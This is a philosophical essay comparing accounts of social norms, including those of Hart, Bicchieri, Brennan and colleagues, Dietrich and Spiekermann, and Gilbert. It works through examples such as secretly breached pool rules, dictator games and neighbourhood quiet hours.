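Suppose people in another country urinate in pools as often as the Moldovans do, but nobody there minds. The frequency would be the same in both countries, but watching the swimmers might still reveal a difference, because only the Moldovans would have a reason to hide what they were doing. As Lawless observes, when people widely but secretly break a rule, the general disapproval explains the secrecy.

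The two conditions explain slightly different reactions. A swimmer who thought the act harmless but knew that others disapproved would hide it without feeling guilty. If she thought it wrong but believed that nobody else cared, she would feel guilty but might not bother to hide it. Most Moldovans both hide it and feel guilty. They are shocked to discover someone else doing it, and the offender, who also condemns the act, is likely to accept the blame. They also encourage one another not to do it.

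A follower of Hart can accept all of this and say that the Moldovans share an opinion, know that they share it, and behave accordingly, and that calling the opinion a norm adds nothing to the explanation. Brennan and colleagues would agree, because they think a norm is just such a cluster of attitudes. The two sides can agree about what every Moldovan thinks and does and still disagree about whether shared condemnation is enough to put a requirement in force. The answer may depend on what norms are for.

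Brennan and colleagues think norms serve mainly to make people accountable to one another, which means giving each person a recognised right to demand something of the others. Norms often help people coordinate, as conventions do, but Southwood and Eriksson point out that norms also exist where people's interests conflict too sharply for coordination, or where nobody needs it. People have reason to want accountability when they share an office kitchen with colleagues who leave their cups unwashed, or live next to someone who dumps litter on their lawn. Each person gives up some authority over their own conduct, provided that the others do the same.

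A right to make demands is different from reliable information about what people will do. The paper describes a parent who only ever tells a child to do what the child was going to do anyway. The child always obeys, but the parent can't really hold the child to account. The Moldovans, by contrast, can't rely on one another to keep the pool clean, but any of them who caught another dirtying it would be entitled to complain.

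Both reviewers find this claim about function puzzling. Henderson thinks the definition already includes the recognition of entitlements, so calling accountability the function of norms is like saying that the function of automobiles is automotive transportation. He adds that coordination and cooperation are also functions of norms on the two best-known philosophical accounts of function.

Gaus doesn't see what in the definition guarantees accountability. He says he disapproves of eating sushi but doesn't hold people who like sushi accountable for it. If most members of a group disapproved of sushi in this way, and knew that they did, the group would seem to satisfy both conditions, yet nobody would claim a right to demand that the others stop. The definition would better fit the book's view of what norms are for if it counted only attitudes that involve making demands on people or blaming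 them.

### When everyone knows

The pool case is appealing partly because people break the rule in secret. Suppose the managers add a dye that turns purple on contact with urine, and the whole pool soon turns purple. Everyone now knows that nearly everyone urinates in the pool. Do the Moldovans still have the norm?

The two conditions can hold even when people know what others do. If the swimmers still think it wrong on Sunday, and know that the others think so too, the norm still exists. If they laugh about it and decide that it can't be so bad after all, the first condition fails, and the norm is gone because their attitudes changed. Southwood and Eriksson say the same about the French rule of calling strangers *vous*. If the French began to call strangers *tu* en masse, the norm would not last long, but the change in conduct would not by itself end it. Henderson reports that the book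 also allows changes in a practice to unravel a norm, since people's expectations respond to what they see others do. Conduct therefore helps keep a norm going, but it is not part of what it is for the norm to exist.

Psychologists would have to establish how long people go on condemning something they know everyone does. Zhang and Steinbach's survey of American drivers shows that disapproval can coexist with visible breaches. But few of those drivers said they often made hand-held calls, and people probably find it easier to keep condemning an occasional lapse than something the whole town does every weekend.

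What some rules require depends on how people generally behave. Southwood and Eriksson discuss a society whose members think that each must pay taxes if, and only if, others generally pay. When nobody pays, nobody has to, so nobody breaks the rule. Such a norm therefore cannot be generally breached, and on their view it still exists when nobody pays, though it requires nothing for the time being. This makes it hard to tell whether a norm has disappeared or just doesn't currently apply. Whenever people stop condemning something because everyone does it, we could say either that they no longer have a norm against it or that they still have a conditional one. To find out, we would have to see whether they went back to blaming offenders once most people conformed again.

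If the pool rule is conditional in this way, the Moldovans think that one must refrain if, and only if, others generally refrain. In the original case others generally don't, although nobody knows it. Then nobody has to refrain and nobody has broken the rule, yet, oddly, the whole population feels guilty anyway. For this to be a norm that most people break, the rule has to forbid urinating in the pool whether or not others do it, which makes it look rather like a moral rule.

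### A social norm or a moral one?

Brennan and colleagues distinguish social from moral norms by people's grounds for their attitudes. A norm is social if those attitudes rest at least partly on a presumed social practice, and moral if they don't rest on one at all. Oxford dons, for example, judge that one must pass the port to the left partly because that is what dons do. Canadians judge that one mustn't murder one's parents, but not because Canadians generally refrain from it. Southwood defends this account of the distinction in *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, after finding difficulties in the usual attempts to base it on the form or content of the principles.

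The pool rule seems to belong with the rule about parents. Someone who objects to urine in a pool will probably say that it is dirty and unfair to other swimmers, and both complaints are equally valid if everyone does it. If the Moldovans think this way, they have a moral norm, and the case doesn't show that a *social* norm can exist without conformity.

Southwood and Eriksson raise this objection themselves, and reply that people only have to believe that the practice exists. A Moldovan may judge that one mustn't urinate in the pool partly because he thinks people here don't, and he may be wrong. A very unobservant don could in principle make the same mistake about the port. The reply rejects one part of Hart's theory but keeps his view that, in the case of conventional rules, a group's general conformity is part of its members' reasons for accepting them. *In Defense of the Practice Theory*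 quotes this view. A practice that people wrongly believe exists can be part of their reasons just as well as a real one.

But the reply works only as long as the secret lasts. Once the pool turns purple, nobody can think that one mustn't do it because people here don't do it. Those who still condemn the act must do so on some other ground, such as the dirt. So on this account a social norm can exist without conformity, but apparently not when everyone knows that people don't conform. Southwood and Eriksson come close to saying this when they write that, if the *vous* rule is a social norm, the French must commonly believe that French people commonly say *vous*.

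This separates two dinner-party circles that the definition had grouped together. In circle C, each guest believes the others write thank-you notes, so "we write notes here" can be part of why she thinks she ought to. In circle B, everyone knows hardly anyone writes them. If the guests there still think they ought to, perhaps because silence seems ungrateful, they have a moral norm rather than a social one.

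Members of circle B might appeal to some other practice. They might think that they owe a note because people in the circle give one another dinners, or because hosts there complain when no note comes. For the pool, Southwood and Eriksson specify a practice of refraining, but their general definition mentions only presumed social practices. Allowing any practice to count is a problem because most obligations have some practice in the background. Henderson points out that people who think spouses must be faithful presumably have the institution of marriage in mind, which would make fidelity a social norm and not a moral one.

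He also sees a danger in the other direction. Brennan and colleagues discount practices that matter only derivatively, as when someone supports a practice for its good results and thinks people ought to protect those results anyway. But much conformity probably comes from concern about harm, fairness or loyalty, and if these are people's real grounds, most social norms may turn out to be moral ones.

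According to a review in the online journal Jotwell, Southwood's paper distinguishes types of judgement, not types of norm. If so, people could make both types of judgement about the same rule. Suppose that 90 out of 100 Moldovans condemn urinating in pools, 50 because it is dirty and 40 only because they think that people there don't do it. When the pool turns purple, showing that people do urinate there, only the 50 still have their reason for condemning it. Whether Moldova still has the norm then depends on whether 50% is a significant proportion, for which the book gives no figure.

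Gaus would draw the distinction differently. He recognises personal norms, which someone holds whatever others think or do, such as condemning slavery in a society that accepts it. Social norms, by contrast, bind people only if enough others accept or follow them, and he thinks some of these are moral too. John Rawls, for example, held that it is rational to act on principles of justice only if others mostly do so too.

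His sharpest criticism concerns what it means to follow a moral norm. In the book, following a norm means doing what it requires because it is the group's norm. But the attitudes behind a moral norm can't rest on the fact that the group has it. So a Moldovan who gets out of the pool because she thinks the alternative is filthy conforms to the moral norm without following it, and she can't coherently follow it as well.

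These criticisms weaken the classification more than they weaken the two conditions, which cover norms of every kind. If "social norm" means any informal requirement in force in a group, the pool rule qualifies whether it is social or moral in the book's sense. It still qualifies after the pool turns purple if enough people continue to condemn the act and know that others do too.

The drawback is that many moral opinions also qualify as norms. Most people in a town may think that they ought to visit their elderly relatives every week, know that their neighbours think so too, and hardly ever go. By the two conditions this is a norm of the town, whereas Hart could call it an ideal. To decide between the two, it would help to know whether neighbours could criticise someone for not visiting without having to explain why it was their business.

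## Sharing money with a stranger: norms as conditional preferences

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one of two strangers some money, say $10, and asks her how much she wants to pass to the other, who has to accept whatever she decides. In the related ultimatum game, the second person can refuse the offer, which leaves both with nothing, so the first may offer half simply because she fears a refusal. A dictator needn't fear a refusal, or a reproach if the two stay anonymous, and she would make the most money by keeping all of it.

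Dictators may share for several reasons. An altruist wants the stranger to be better off, and a benevolent person enjoys giving. Someone else might share because she thinks people in her position generally do, and that others expect it of her. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri separates these motives in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), and notes that they can be hard to tell apart from behavior alone. Changing what dictators believe about other dictators helps distinguish them. News that most people kept everything gives an altruist no reason to keep more, but it may well lead someone who was only following a norm to do so.

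### What others do and what others approve of

Bicchieri and Erte Xiao tried this in *Do the Right Thing* (2009). They told some dictators what other people had done, some what other people thought one should do, and some both, and compared them with dictators who heard nothing. The two messages can conflict, as when most people approve of sharing but most have kept the money. In *Nudging with Care* (2019), Bicchieri and Dimant report that the message about conduct then had more influence, and that adding the message about approval could make no difference.

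We would expect this if people want to share only when others do. But learning what others do can also change people's beliefs about what others approve of. Bicchieri and Dimant point out that people readily infer that others approve of a common act, but are slower to infer from common approval that others act on it. A dictator who hears that most people praised sharing and then kept the money may decide that the praise wasn't serious. Both her empirical and her normative expectations would then have fallen, and we couldn't tell from her choice alone which of them mattered.

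In a later experiment that Bicchieri and Dimant describe, telling people what others had done worked less well. It used a trust game, in which an investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides how much to return. Some trustees read that most participants in an earlier survey had returned at least half. Others read that most had said a trustee should return at least half. Some also faced a penalty for returning less than half, though it was smaller than what they would save. If an investor starts with $10 and sends $5, the trustee receives $15, and returning half costs her $7.50. If the investor sends all $10, returning half costs her $15. When returning half cost more, combining the penalty with the message about what others had done made trustees less generous. The researchers' explanation is that a trustee with a lot to lose could tell herself that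 the people in the survey had had less at stake, but would find it harder to reinterpret a statement about what one should do.

People may also choose their empirical expectations to suit themselves. In another of the experiments, participants rolled a die in private and could gain by lying about the result. Beforehand, they judged which of two messages was true, for instance that the majority lied or that it did not. Only some knew at that point that they would roll a die. Those who knew distorted their beliefs about how common lying was, but not about whether people approved of it. So when someone says she doesn't follow a rule because nobody else does, her belief about others may partly be an excuse.

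There is also contrary evidence from outside the laboratory. In 2007 Schultz and colleagues told households how their electricity use compared with that of other homes in the area. Heavy users cut down, but light users began to use more. When the researchers added a smiling face for the light users, they kept their consumption low, although they still knew that others used more. Bicchieri and Dimant also mention a littering experiment by Cialdini and colleagues in which a message against littering had more effect than the litter itself. A household that already uses little electricity gives up less by carrying on than a dictator does by handing over half her money, which may be why a sign of approval was enough. It would be rash to generalize the 2009 result to every rule that people approve of and break.

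If people in the dictator game share more after hearing that others do, they must already have been ready to share on that condition. Counting the generous dictators would not reveal this kind of readiness, on which Bicchieri bases her account of norms.

### Bicchieri's conditions

*The Rules We Live By* defines a social norm for mixed-motive games, which are situations where people's interests conflict but where they could also gain jointly. Let R be a rule, P a population and S a type of situation that we can represent as such a game. R is a social norm in P if a sufficiently large part of P consists of people who each meet two conditions:

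1. *Contingency*: she knows that the rule R exists and applies to situations of type S.
2. *Conditional preference*: she prefers to conform to R in situations of type S, on condition that
   - (a) she believes that a sufficiently large part of P conforms to R in such situations, and either
   - (b) she believes that a sufficiently large part of P expects her to conform, or
   - (b′) she believes that a sufficiently large part of P expects her to conform, prefers her to conform, and may sanction her behaviour.

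Clause (b) covers people who conform once they think others expect it, and (b′) covers people who also need to expect a reward or punishment.

Bicchieri calls people who meet both conditions "conditional followers". The population *follows* the norm if enough of its conditional followers also hold the beliefs in (a) and in (b) or (b′), and therefore prefer to conform. These beliefs are among the things the preference is conditional on and, as with Lewis's Odysseus, someone can have a conditional preference while the condition is false. A rule can therefore be a norm in a population whose members don't conform to it and don't expect one another to.

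Her later *Diagnosing Norms* (2017) gives a simpler definition. A social norm is a rule that people prefer to conform to on condition that they believe most people in their reference network conform to it and think they ought to. The reference network is the people whose conduct and opinions matter to someone making a particular decision. These people may be scattered. A Pakistani man in Milan, for example, cared only about the honour code of relatives and friends in his home village.

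This version also no longer requires a mixed-motive game, which is probably an improvement, because the dictator game doesn't strictly fit the earlier definition. When two people divide a fixed $10, every dollar one gets is a dollar the other loses, so they have no joint gain to make.

### How expectations change a choice

Bicchieri thinks a norm can turn one game into another. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, a player is sure to do better by cheating, or defecting, only if she cares solely about her own payoff. The table compares such a player with one who follows a norm of cooperation, using the sums of money in *The Rules We Live By*.

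| What the two players do | Money for you | Ranking if you care only about money | Ranking if you follow the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $3 | Second | Best |
| Both defect | $1 | Third | Second |
| You defect, the other cooperates | $4 | Best | Third |
| You cooperate, the other defects | $0 | Worst | Worst |

The norm follower wants to cooperate with a cooperator and to defect against a defector. Suppose we score her outcomes 3, 2, 1 and 0 from best to worst, although her ranking fixes only their order. Let p be the chance, as she sees it, that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is worth 3p on average, and defecting is worth p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − p, so cooperating is better when p is more than a half. Other scores could change this threshold, but a player who cared only about money would defect whatever p was.

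People also differ in how much a norm matters to them. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, present a formula that starts with a player's own money and subtracts a penalty for a breach. The penalty is the largest loss that the breach causes to anyone else, multiplied by a number k for the player's sensitivity to the norm. Suppose that the norm is to pass on half of $10 and that a dictator passes x dollars, where x is at most 5. Her utility is then

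(10 − x) − k(5 − x).

Each extra dollar she gives costs her one dollar and reduces the penalty by k. So she gives half if k is more than 1 and nothing if k is less than 1. A dictator who gives $2 fits neither case, so the formula is at best a simplification.

A later version of the formula applies the penalty only if the player expects the others to follow some rule. The recipient in the dictator game makes no choices, so "the others" would have to mean other dictators. Someone with a k of 2 would give $5 if she thought other dictators followed the norm and nothing if she thought they didn't, even though her sensitivity to the norm would be the same in both cases.

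### A hundred people

In a hypothetical population of 100, everyone knows the rule and believes that most of the others think one ought to follow it. Ten people conform whatever anyone else does, 70 conform if they expect at least half of the population to do so, and 20 never conform.

| Share that people expect to conform | Unconditional conformers who conform | Conditional followers who conform | Share that conforms |
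|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 70 | 10% |
| 80% | 10 of 10 | 70 of 70 | 80% |

Both expectations turn out to be correct, so nobody has a reason to change her mind in either state. The 70 have the same conditional preference in both states, so if 70 out of 100 is a large enough part of the population, the same norm exists in both, although the population follows it only when people expect 80%.

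The ten who always conform don't count towards the norm, because their preference isn't conditional. If all 100 were like them, Bicchieri would say they had a shared habit or a moral rule rather than a social norm. So on her account, even full conformity isn't enough for a social norm.

How long the low state could last depends on how the thresholds are spread. *The Rules We Live By* allows people to differ over how many others must conform. Suppose that ten of the 70 need to expect only 10% conformity, another ten need 20%, and so on up to 70%. If everyone expects 10% conformity, 20 people conform. Once everyone has noticed this, 30 conform, and so on until conformity reaches 80%. Conformity couldn't stay low for long in this population unless people failed to notice what others were doing. In the original example, none of the 70 conform until expected conformity reaches 50%.

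An observer of the low state would see 90 people breaking the rule and couldn't tell the 70 from the 20. *Diagnosing Norms* suggests asking people what they would do if most of their reference network behaved differently, but says it is better to run experiments that change their expectations. For an unfollowed norm, we would have to convince people that others conform and see whether they then conform too.

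*Stratified social norms* (van Wietmarschen 2023) gives an everyday example of the difficulty. Passengers on the London tube avoid looking at one another. Van Wietmarschen would often rather watch people than look at shoes or advertisements if many others did the same, or if hardly anyone disapproved. If enough passengers feel this way, the rule against looking is a social norm by Bicchieri's definition, but van Wietmarschen admits it is hard to say whether most do. It would be even harder to tell if everyone were already looking at one another.

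### Does the norm need expectations to exist?

Bicchieri sometimes writes as if a norm can't exist without being followed. In the introduction to the same chapter, she says "the very existence of a social norm" depends on enough people expecting others to follow it. A few pages later, she includes empirical and normative expectations among four necessary conditions for a norm to exist. If we take this literally, the 100 people no longer have a norm once they come to expect only 10% conformity.

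Similarly, in later works, Bicchieri and Dimant write that social norms need both a descriptive and a normative component to exist, and Bicchieri and Sontuoso define norms as regularities in behaviour. But both works also distinguish whether a norm exists from whether people follow it. Bicchieri and Dimant describe two communities in which people believe that others disapprove of bribery. There is evidence that bribery is rare in one community and common in the other. They say that a norm against bribery exists in both, though fewer people may follow it where bribes are common.

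The formal definition should probably count most, because Bicchieri presents it as the precise statement and herself concludes that a norm may exist and not be followed. There would also be little point in distinguishing conditional followers from people whose conditions are met if expectations were necessary for a norm to exist. A note in *Diagnosing Norms* repeats that a norm may exist but not be followed at a given time because people's expectations aren't met. Van Wietmarschen reads her the same way, and calls a norm "operative" when people's expectations are met and they prefer to conform.

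Some of the passages that appear to conflict can be reconciled. For instance, when Bicchieri says that a norm is an equilibrium, she adds that this holds when the conditions are fulfilled. The sentence in the introduction is harder to reconcile, but it may describe the usual case, since people follow most of the norms she discusses.

### The dinner guests and the swimmers

On this reading, the four quantities used for the dinner-party circles aren't enough to determine whether a circle has a norm. In circle B, everyone knows that hardly anyone writes thank-you notes, though nearly everyone thinks guests ought to. The circle still has the norm if enough members would write again once they expected the others to. If they are so used to not writing that nothing would make them start again, the circle has only an opinion about what guests ought to do.

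Members of Circle D privately think the notes they write are silly, but the circle can have the norm without endorsing it. It is enough that members write because they expect others to write and to mind when someone doesn't. Lawless rejects Bicchieri's theory on other grounds, but counts it as a strength that the theory allows norms without general approval.

The Moldovan swimmers are a more awkward case. Each believes, as in clauses (a) and (b), that the others use the toilet and condemn those who don't. Yet they urinate in the pool. *Diagnosing Norms* holds that if you choose A over B, you prefer A, all things considered. The swimmers therefore don't prefer to refrain, even though they think that others refrain and expect them to. By the 2017 definition, they seem to have no norm.

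The Moldovans could still have a norm under the 2006 definition, through clause (b′). Bicchieri applies this clause to rules against premarital sex, which some people break because they can hide it but would follow if they risked a sanction. If enough Moldovans would get out of the pool when someone could catch them, they are conditional followers and the norm exists. If they would carry on even in front of their neighbours, Bicchieri's definition rules out a norm, however sincerely they condemn one another, while the account in *Explaining Norms* would allow one.

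### The Chastians

Galoob and Hill describe two more imaginary peoples that Brennan and colleagues use as counterexamples to Bicchieri. One is the Chastians, virtually all of whom live chastely. But they would want to live under a norm requiring unchaste behaviour if others behaved unchastely and expected everyone to do so. On Bicchieri's account they seem to have that norm already, although nobody follows it or thinks people ought to.

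Bicchieri can reply that a norm doesn't need endorsement. *The Rules We Live By* describes women who dislike wearing a veil and don't think anyone ought to, but who wear one because each thinks the others believe she should. It would be odd to deny that they live under a norm. But these women feel pressure to conform, and any of them who went without a veil would be blamed. A Chastian who remains chaste feels no such pressure, and nobody would blame her if she stopped.

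She might also say that a norm can exist as a disposition, just as sugar is soluble even when dry. This fits her definition, but it makes norms very common. Suppose that the staff of a firm would divide pay rises by seniority if the others did so and expected the same of them, and by education if the others did and expected that instead. Both rules could then be norms of the firm at once, although they conflict. Bicchieri accepts something similar for what she calls descriptive norms, which depend on empirical expectations alone. In *The Rules We Live By*, she counts the rules of keeping left and keeping right on the sidewalk as two such norms. This reasonably describes what people are ready to do, but two incompatible requirements can hardly both be in force in the same office.

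The contingency condition could rule out the Chastians' norm if they had never heard of a rule requiring unchastity. But it is unclear what the condition requires. If people have to know that the rule is a norm among them, the definition is circular. If they only have to know of the rule, the Chastians could meet the condition by reading about another country that had the rule.

A better answer would be to change the definition slightly, so that a rule is in force when enough people are conditional followers and enough of them also believe that others think they ought to conform, whether or not they expect others to conform. This excludes the Chastians, because none of them believes that the others now demand unchastity. It keeps the norm against bribery in the corrupt community, where people still believe that others disapprove. It also keeps the norm among the 100 people when only ten conform.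 Bicchieri could no longer say that there is a norm in circle F, where people might write again but most believe that nobody thinks they ought to. That seems acceptable, since a guest there has no reason to think that anyone requires a note from her.

### The Philanthropians

The Philanthropians disapprove of people who don't give away part of their income, but virtually all of them prefer to spend the money on luxuries. Brennan and colleagues think the Philanthropians have a norm of giving, which would show that a norm can exist without a desire to conform. According to Galoob and Hill, Brennan and colleagues explain the norm by the Philanthropians' disapproval of one another.

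Whether this is a counterexample depends on what "prefer" means. *Diagnosing Norms* warns against confusing preferring something with liking it better. Someone who adores chocolate but is allergic to it may prefer vanilla, because that is what she chooses, all things considered. Similarly, a Philanthropian might long for a yacht and still give her money away if she thought that others were giving and expected her to. She would then be a conditional follower, and Bicchieri could agree that the norm exists. Her buying luxuries now doesn't rule this out, because she may see nobody else giving.

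We can remove this way out by supposing that the Philanthropians would keep buying luxuries even if everyone else gave, expected them to give, and might punish them for refusing. The two accounts then disagree. Bicchieri wants a definition to state conditions under which people will act consistently with their normative beliefs, and in this country no change in expectations would make people do so. She could call giving an ideal that the Philanthropians share.

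Brennan and colleagues could answer that disapproval may make the Philanthropians hide their purchases, as it makes the swimmers hide what they do. This seems right, but if a Philanthropian hides her new car to avoid blame, it would be strange if no amount of blame could get her to give. People so immune to pressure are probably rare, so the example is a weaker objection to Bicchieri's account as a way of predicting behaviour than as a definition of "norm".

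### Whose opinions count?

Lawless objects that Bicchieri's account needs norms to exist before it can explain them. The argument adapts Hart's objection to the command theory of law, which says that laws are the general commands of a sovereign. A sovereign, on this theory, is someone whom the members of a community habitually obey. Hart pointed out that a parliament can't issue a command until there are rules about who its members are and how they make decisions. Even a king usually owes his position to rules of succession. So some laws have to come before the sovereign's commands, and the theory can't explain those laws.

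Lawless compares the reference network to the sovereign, and people's conditional preferences to the habit of obedience. In one of Bicchieri's examples, a new mother in Sierra Leone may become convinced that colostrum, the first milk after birth, is good for her baby, but she won't feed it to the baby if her mother-in-law and the older women of the village object. Lawless argues that if many young mothers defer to the same sort of people, this is probably because a social norm already gives mothers-in-law and elders authority over childcare. Bicchieri would then be explaining the rule about colostrum by relying on another norm that she hasn't explained.

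One reply is that a reference network needn't have authority. Bicchieri and Dimant define it as the people whose actions or beliefs someone takes into account when deciding what to do, and it takes research to find out who they are. In work on sanitation in India, they were surprised to learn that the network for such decisions included family and close friends but not neighbours. A dictator who adjusts her gift after hearing what other participants did also takes those strangers into account, though no norm seems to have given them authority over her.

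Bicchieri could also apply her account to the norm of deference itself. Young mothers may prefer to defer to their mothers-in-law on condition that other young mothers do so and that the village thinks they ought to. Lawless can then ask why the village's opinion matters to them. The questions stop if at some point people fear the anger of those around them or want to please them, because neither motive requires a norm.

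This answer is open to Lawless's complaint that Bicchieri sometimes treats deferring to other people's judgement and avoiding their anger as the same thing. A young mother who gives in because she dreads a scene may think her mother-in-law has no business interfering, whereas one who defers to her as an elder thinks she has a right to decide. Conditional preferences can explain why both women withhold the colostrum, but fear alone can't explain why the second thinks her mother-in-law is entitled to object.

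## A neighbourhood agrees on quiet hours: norms made by commitment or communication

People who complain about a neighbour's music at midnight usually think they have a right to complain, and they may trace that right to an earlier agreement among the neighbours. In a 2025 draft of *What are social norms?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a well-attended neighbourhood meeting where one resident says that keeping the noise down after 10 p.m. has become good practice there. Everybody nods and sees everybody else nodding, and the neighbours regularly refer back to that moment in later discussions. On their view, the nodding either created a norm or renewed an existing one.

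Suppose the resident was wrong about the past, and the street has always been noisy until well after midnight. The meeting ends at nine. Does the street have a norm of quiet at half past nine, before anyone has had a chance to keep it? Does it have one a year later, if every household has stayed as noisy as before?

Lewis would say there is no convention of quiet at either time, because there is no regularity in behaviour. On the attitude accounts, the answer depends on what the neighbours think people ought to do and what they know about one another's opinions. Dietrich and Spiekermann look instead at what the neighbours communicated.

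### What the neighbours have to communicate

They take a social norm to be a requirement that exists because of a process of communication within a group. A norm requiring some conduct C exists if, and only if, and because this condition holds:

> "Enough members communicate to enough members that they want that C is obligatory."

Communicating something means expressing it and having the other person perceive it. People can express support in words, by nodding, by conforming, by telling off those who don't conform, and sometimes by saying nothing. They must express that they want the conduct to be obligatory, not just that they want it to happen. Dietrich and Spiekermann doubt that people have made a norm if they all tell each other they want people to dress properly but all reject any obligation to do so.

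"Enough" could mean a majority, and enough people must each perceive all the expressions that count. Say there are three neighbours, and two of them are enough. Ann and Ben each ask for quiet. Ann and Ben hear Ann's request, while Ben and Carol hear Ben's. Each request has reached two people, but only Ben has heard both, so the condition fails. Likewise, if the two ends of the street held separate meetings and neither end heard about the other's meeting, each end might have a norm of quiet, but the street as a whole would not, even if every resident had expressed agreement.

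At half past nine the condition holds, provided people nodded to say they wanted quiet to be obligatory, not just that they would enjoy it. So the norm exists before anyone has conformed to it. This seems right. If a resident started drilling at a quarter past ten that night and his neighbours complained, it would be odd for him to reply that there was no norm yet because nobody had followed it.

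Norms can also arise more gradually. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine regulars who have met at a pub every Tuesday for three months to play darts, and who then start criticising anyone who doesn't show up. Conforming helps create the norm here, but only as a form of communication, so others have to notice it and understand it as a sign of support. Quiet is a poor sign, since a silent house may just be empty. On the noisy street, people would have to communicate mostly through what they say and what they complain about.

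### Two requirements and a dream

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that communication should matter more than what people think, because any account of social norms should meet two requirements. The first is that norms exist because of actions. A promise exists because somebody made it, whatever the two parties now think or intend, and laws and contracts also depend at least partly on the acts that made them. The second is that norms rest on something irreducibly social, which goes beyond any summary of facts about individuals. For example, systematically shutting gum-chewers out of conversations is irreducibly social because the group's members have to interact to organise it, whereas the fact that each member expects everyone to speak French is only a summary of individual expectations.

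Accounts based on individual attitudes fail both requirements, because attitudes are states, not actions, and each person has her own. Accounts based only on conforming conduct usually meet the first requirement but not the second. But a defender of attitude accounts needn't accept that people make norms. A reputation is also a social fact, and it consists in what people think of someone. If norms are more like reputations than promises, the first requirement is a mistake, and the comparison with promises doesn't support it.

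An example called The Dream supports the second requirement. All the members of a group independently dream that the others expect everyone to behave in a certain way. They wake up believing it, come to expect the same of everyone themselves, and act accordingly. They now have the attitudes and the practice, but Dietrich and Spiekermann think they have only the illusion of a norm, because many isolated people came to share these attitudes by coincidence. In a 2024 draft, they had used a similar dream against a weaker version of their own condition, which required only that people believe others had expressed support.

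The Dream is less of a problem for the account in *Explaining Norms*, which requires people to *know* that others have the relevant attitudes. A belief that comes from a dream isn't knowledge, even if it is true. The dreamers would gain this knowledge once they saw one another conform and heard one another complain. But by then they would be communicating, and might well meet the communication condition too. So the two accounts differ about the dreamers only briefly, if at all. The example is more of a problem for accounts on which true beliefs about others are enough, however people formed them.

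### Blue doors and insincere nods

Suppose the local mafia boss orders everyone to paint their front doors blue. Nearly everyone obeys out of fear and pretends to approve. Enough people then seem to have communicated to enough others that they want blue doors to be obligatory, but it is strange to say that the neighbourhood has a norm of painting doors blue.

Dietrich and Spiekermann, who give this example, consider two stricter conditions. One requires people to communicate truthfully, meaning that they do want the obligation. The other requires them to communicate credibly, meaning that those who perceive their support believe it is real. Either condition would exclude the norm, since only the boss wants blue doors and the pretence fools nobody.

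They still keep the original condition. In a realistic version of the story, they think, people's faces or lack of enthusiasm for blue would reveal their real views, and such mixed signals don't amount to expressing support. If people pretended so consistently that nobody doubted them, the norm would arguably exist. Similarly, legislators who secretly dislike a bill still make it law by voting for it, and a contract exists once the parties have expressed their agreement, whatever they privately thought.

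This is easier to accept for the neighbourhood meeting. Suppose all the residents enjoy loud music at night, but each nods to avoid seeming selfish and goes home believing that the others want quiet. Anyone who turns up her stereo at eleven can expect complaints, and she can't answer that they are insincere, because she doesn't know they are.

Laura Valentini's *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?* (2024) takes the opposite view. If people queued only because they wrongly believed that others accepted the rule of queuing, nobody would think it really wrong to jump the queue, and the norm would be "in some sense, an illusion". Once the residents discovered what they all thought about music, Valentini would presumably say that they had never had the norm, while Dietrich and Spiekermann would say that they had had a norm which none of them wanted. The residents would probably find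 the second description more natural.

The legal comparison is less helpful in the case of the mafia boss. Courts don't generally hold people to contracts they signed at gunpoint, so the law doesn't depend only on outward signs either. The condition requiring credible communication may be the best of the three. It allows for a norm at the meeting, where people believe the pretence, but not for a norm about painting doors, where everyone knows why everyone else is painting.

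### Gilbert's joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert also thinks people make norms by openly expressing something to one another, but she thinks these norms are harder to undo. In *Joint Commitment* (2015), she starts with a personal decision. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, then absent-mindedly walks the other way. She has made a mistake, because her decision still stands, though she could have cancelled it at any time by changing her mind.

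A joint commitment is one that two or more people impose on themselves together. Suppose Bob asks Lily, "Shall we dance?" and she says yes. Each has openly expressed readiness to be jointly committed with the other, and both know it, which is enough to create the commitment. Neither can now cancel it alone, unless they have a special understanding that allows it. If Bob wanders off, Lily has the standing to demand that he come back, and to rebuke him if he doesn't. People who each announce their own policies, as AI companies have done in some pledges about testing, are not necessarily expressing this kind of readiness.

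On Gilbert's view, as Dietrich and Spiekermann summarise it, a social norm exists roughly when the members of a group are jointly committed to accept an obligation as a body. The nods at the meeting could easily create such a commitment, so here too the norm could exist by half past nine. Dietrich and Spiekermann class joint commitment as a collective attitude, so they conclude that Gilbert's account meets their second requirement but not their first. This seems a little unfair, because Gilbert holds that in the basic case people create a joint commitment only by expressing something to one another, and expressing something is an action.

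Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that users of London Underground escalators have a norm but are too loose a group to have collective attitudes. A family that moves into the street in March raises a similar difficulty, since they never agreed to the quiet hours. Gilbert does allow that an existing joint commitment can give some people the power to commit the rest, as when Jane tells her husband to decide where they go and he agrees. A residents' association could work this way, but people who rent a flat don't usually think they have joined one.

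### Valentini's commitments

Newcomers are less of a problem if the commitments behind a norm belong to individuals. In *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, Valentini (2021) defines norms as requirements that enough people in a given context accept as binding, where this acceptance is typically common knowledge. Accepting a requirement means robustly intending it to serve as a standard for one's own behaviour and that of others. Valentini calls such intentions commitments, but people need not make them to anyone else. In her later summary of her 2023 book's argument, acceptance also includes believing that people ought to conform.

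On this view, wanting a norm isn't enough to create one. Valentini points out that many people seem to want stricter environmental requirements to serve as general standards, yet this shared desire hasn't produced the norms. The nods at the meeting are therefore only evidence of commitment. If most residents nodded but decided on the way home to forget about the quiet hours, the street has no norm on this view, although on Dietrich and Spiekermann's account it still has one until the neighbours start to show that they have changed their minds.

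### A year of noise

A norm can outlast the communication that made it, as a promise does, but according to Dietrich and Spiekermann it can't last long without occasional reaffirmation. Promises, laws and contracts typically don't need this. They suggest that norms mostly cease once it is obvious that nobody endorses or enforces them on occasions that call for it. Eighty years ago, for instance, Western Europe had a norm that men should have short hair. That norm no longer exists, because fewer men conform and people increasingly ignore those who still object to long hair.

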